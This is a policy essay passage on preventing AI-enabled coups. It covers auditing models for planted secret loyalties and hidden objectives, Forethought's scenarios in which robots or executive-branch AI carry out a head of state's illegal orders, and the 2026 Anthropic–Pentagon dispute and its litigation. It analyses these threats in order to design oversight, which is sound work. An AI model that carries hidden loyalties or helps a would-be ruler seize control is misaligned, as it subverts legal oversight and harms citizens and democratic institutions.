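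Similarity between models is harder to measure, but a regulator could directly test whether different developers' auditors miss the same problems. It could commission a set of models, plant secret loyalties in some of them, and have each developer's auditors look for the loyalties without consulting one another. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues, shows that this is possible on a small scale. Four teams examined a model that Anthropic's researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. Three found the goal, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. If two auditors each missed 30 percent of 100 planted loyalties, both would miss about 9 of the same loyalties if their misses were independent and about 22 if their misses had a correlation of 0.6, a difference large enough to distinguish from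 chance.

A good score on one measure of independence should not make up for failure on another. Two companies with different owners and different models are not independent if one landlord can lock both out of their data centres. But no frontier developer would pass a test that forbade every shared supplier, because TSMC makes chips for them all. The law would have to set a period for which each developer must be able to operate without any supplier it shares with a rival. That period should be longer than the government would need to restore the supply or stop whoever had cut it off.

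## The government as the single actor

Rivals, auditors and inspectors all rely on a government to stop a developer that has gone too far, but the danger may come from the government itself. Forethought ranks heads of state and military officials alongside the leaders of AI companies as the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. Heads of state and military officials could obtain AI systems without owning a developer, by buying or licensing them or by ordering the company to supply them.

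In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state insists during an international crisis that new military robots obey the commander-in-chief. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no rule for which comes first, so they sometimes carry out illegal orders. In another, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI that makes only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, but AI replaces the staff anyway, and judges under pressure allow it.

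Having several developers would prevent neither outcome if one of them accepted the president's terms. In 2026 the Pentagon punished a developer for refusing its terms.

### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not at first see these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

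That autumn the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* notes, for example, that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not rule this out.

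On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" and that none of them would have a veto over it. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

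### What the Pentagon did, and who replaced Claude

Anthropic did not agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to replace them. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Read literally, Hegseth's order would have cut Anthropic off from its chip and cloud suppliers, because they also sell to the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the dispute. The company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. If a president could lawfully give such an order, no American developer would be independent of the government, no matter how many there were.

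OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal the same day. xAI had already signed one and Google was close to doing so, according to Common Dreams, which cites The New York Times. By May, the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* listed eight suppliers for classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reports that ChatGPT and other systems would replace Claude on those networks. The Pentagon has less choice than the list suggests, because several of the eight mainly sell chips or cloud computing and only OpenAI and Google are leading developers.

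It is unclear how much the Pentagon gained by switching. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the deal rules out uses including mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and has more guardrails than Anthropic's. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* calls the surveillance claim misleading at best, and The Intercept (2026) notes that OpenAI has offered no proof. If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon accepted much of what it had punished Anthropic for requesting. If the critics are right, the Pentagon took less than a day to find a leading developer that would accept its terms.

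### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10, which covers military systems, concerns sabotage by "an adversary". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act concerns sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review exclusions under that act.

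In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. The Pentagon's behaviour weakened its case. The day after it formally declared Anthropic a risk, an undersecretary emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. However, Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

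The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result under the other statute on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute about an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Bloomberg Government, she had criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May.

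On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

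For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business unless a higher court overturns it. Parts of the government never stopped working with the company. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring.

### Who benefits when a supplier is replaceable

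The dispute supports one argument for a plurality requirement. Claude was the first AI model the military approved for classified data. Without an alternative, a private company's terms would have limited what an elected government could do with its armed forces. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in court, argues that officials accountable to the public should set the terms of war, not "profit-seeking corporations". Even someone who agrees with both of Anthropic's limits might worry that another company could use the same leverage to demand something worse.

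But a government that can replace any supplier can also replace one that refuses to help with something wrong. A president planning a takeover needs only enough developers to agree to provide the necessary systems. Suppose, as an invented example, that each developer independently has a 40 percent chance of agreeing to an improper demand.

| Arrangement | Chance that the president succeeds in buying the systems |
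|---|---|
| One developer | 40% |
| Three developers, any of which can supply everything | 78% |
| Three developers, at least two of which must agree | 35% |
| Eight developers, at least two of which must agree | 89% |

A law could forbid any developer to supply more than half of the military's AI, so that a president trying to take over would need at least two developers to agree to help. This would make the president slightly less likely to succeed with three developers than with one, but with eight to choose from, the president would probably find two that agree. To prevent a takeover by the government, the law would therefore also have to restrict how quickly officials can drop a supplier and give its share to another.

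Developers would not decide independently in practice. Seeing what happened to Anthropic may make other executives more willing to agree and their employees less willing. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that more than a hundred Google workers asked for similar limits on military use of Gemini. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* reports that OpenAI itself told the government that Anthropic should not get the label.

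The table may also make a sole developer look safer than it is. A government with no alternative has more reason to force the developer to cooperate, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act.

If all developers refused the same uses, the government could not play them off against one another, but an agreement to refuse might be illegal. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. The Supreme Court held that this was an illegal boycott, even though the lawyers had a political aim. Developers who refused for reasons other than money would have a better defence, but it could still fail.

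Congress could avoid the problem by writing the limits into law, as Amodei urged in an interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed. A statute would apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon could not escape the limits by switching suppliers. It would also answer AFPI's objection, because members of Congress are accountable to voters too.

### Oversight that concentrates power and oversight that divides it

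Shared oversight could give a government even more leverage over developers. Suppose that in February 2026 every developer had needed a licence to train frontier models, and an agency under the president issued the licences. The administration could then have threatened to stop Anthropic's research as well as its sales to the government, and it could have done this without mentioning the dispute, by finding fault with the company's safety tests. Companies might capture such an agency, but a president could control it more directly by appointing its head.

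Procedural rules can make this harder. The legal affairs site Lawfare contrasts the two statutes in the Anthropic case. Under section 3252, the Pentagon decides alone, need not warn the company and can sometimes block judicial review. The Supply Chain Security Act provides for a council of several agencies, 30 days' notice and review by the appeals court. Yet the Pentagon has so far won under this act, despite its stronger safeguards. The act lets an agency head postpone the notice by declaring an urgent national security interest, and the court accepted this. A law on AI oversight would need a narrower emergency exception, perhaps one that expires after a few days unless a judge renews it.

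A law could divide the main powers as follows:

- Congress would set the capability thresholds and penalties, so that the agency could not invent a requirement for one company.
- The agency could halt a model's training or use for a short period, such as 14 days, but would need a court's approval to continue.
- Independent auditors, whom a common fund would pay, would send their findings to the agency and Congress at the same time.
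- States could still inspect developers and sue them, as California has done with OpenAI.

Each of these bodies has weaknesses. The president's party may control Congress, and Congress could pass a law that overrides the states. Auditors need security clearances from the executive to examine military systems. Making the agency formally independent may not help much, since the Supreme Court has allowed President Trump to remove members of several independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals.

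Courts are slow and tend to defer to the military. Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic within four weeks, but the appeals court took seven months to rule. In April, it refused to suspend the label while the case was pending, partly because it did not want judges to manage how the military obtained AI during a war. A president attempting a takeover would probably claim an emergency too.

Dividing authority also makes it harder to stop a dangerous developer quickly. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making it easy to halt development for a short time but difficult to order a developer to do anything else. But an agency that halted all but one developer could create the single actor it was supposed to prevent. Any exemption from a halt should therefore need approval from outside the executive, especially one for a military or intelligence project.

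### Limits on how officials use AI

Forethought would bar government AI from serving partisan interests and would limit how much military AI one person can command. Amodei has a similar concern about autonomous weapons. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that his main worry is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

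The limit on command would be difficult to write in the United States, where the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief of the armed forces. The president can already order any unit to act, but thousands of people have to carry out the order. A law could preserve some of the protection this provides without taking away the president's command. It could require officers in separate units to confirm orders to large groups of armed robots, and limit how many any one officer controls. That limit would have to be well below the strength of the few battalions that past coups have needed. It would also have to be based on what the systems can do, because a thousand surveillance drones are less dangerous than a thousand armed ones.

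Forethought also wants all developers to train their AI to obey the law and to refuse to help plant secret loyalties in other systems. American soldiers already have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders. If the law required AI to do the same, a president would gain much less by switching suppliers, since every replacement would refuse such orders too.

Such a rule would have to specify who decides what is lawful. The Pentagon's own lawyers would usually be the first to interpret "all lawful uses", so the phrase may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The Insurrection Act lets a president use troops inside the country in some circumstances, so an AI system might reasonably conclude that an order to send armed robots against protesters was legal. A system that judged every order for itself could also be wrong in battle, and unelected engineers would have shaped its judgement.

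One compromise would be a short list of orders that every system must refuse, such as orders to arrest legislators to prevent a vote, seize ballots or disable the courts. Systems would refer other doubtful orders to an officer outside the chain of command. Before the military used a supplier's systems, an independent body could test them with simulated orders, without prescribing how the supplier trains them.

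The Anthropic dispute suggests two reasons to put this in a statute. First, Anthropic limited the Pentagon's use of Claude only by contract, and it could not have stopped officials from breaking that contract because it could not see what they asked Claude to do. Second, the appeals court accepted that a model's built-in restrictions could help make it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon was demanding only lawful uses, so the ruling does not directly cover a model that refuses unlawful orders. But officials who considered an order lawful might treat the refusal as a defect and exclude the model, so the statute would have to forbid that.

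### Developers in other countries

A president can command, license or buy from every developer in the United States, but has much less power over developers abroad. Forethought warns that a coup in the leading country might let the plotters dominate the rest of the world. If developers in other countries had comparable AI, those countries could defend themselves against hacking and new weapons, publish evidence of the coup, and give its opponents AI that the plotters did not control.

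Foreign developers would do less to prevent the coup itself. They could not stop robots that already surrounded a legislature. A government could also block access to their services, though not to open models people had already downloaded. The closest foreign competitors are Chinese, and China's government has power over them. Foreign developers may prevent one country from dominating the world, but that does little for someone who fears control by a government if a second government can control its own country in the same way.

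Developers in allied democracies might be a better check, but they would need their own computing supply. Many rely on American chips and cloud services, and an American president could order the companies that provide them to stop. Allied governments could buy a reserve of chips and keep it in data centres under their own control.

The main objection is that a foreign developer advanced enough to restrain the American government could also draw it into a race. In Forethought's military scenario, officials rush to deploy the robots because of tension with a foreign rival. A president can also cite a foreign threat to justify secret projects, emergency powers and exemptions from oversight.

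The United States and China are already in a race, so their choice is mostly about how to manage it. If both accepted the same limits on development and could verify each other's compliance, neither would gain much by hurrying, and each would still have AI that the other's leaders could not command. Verification would be harder than inspecting companies at home, because each government would have to let foreigners examine some of its most secret systems. Governments have more choice with allies. Sharing safety research and defensive tools with an allied developer would strengthen it as a check and add less to the race than sharing methods for training stronger models would.
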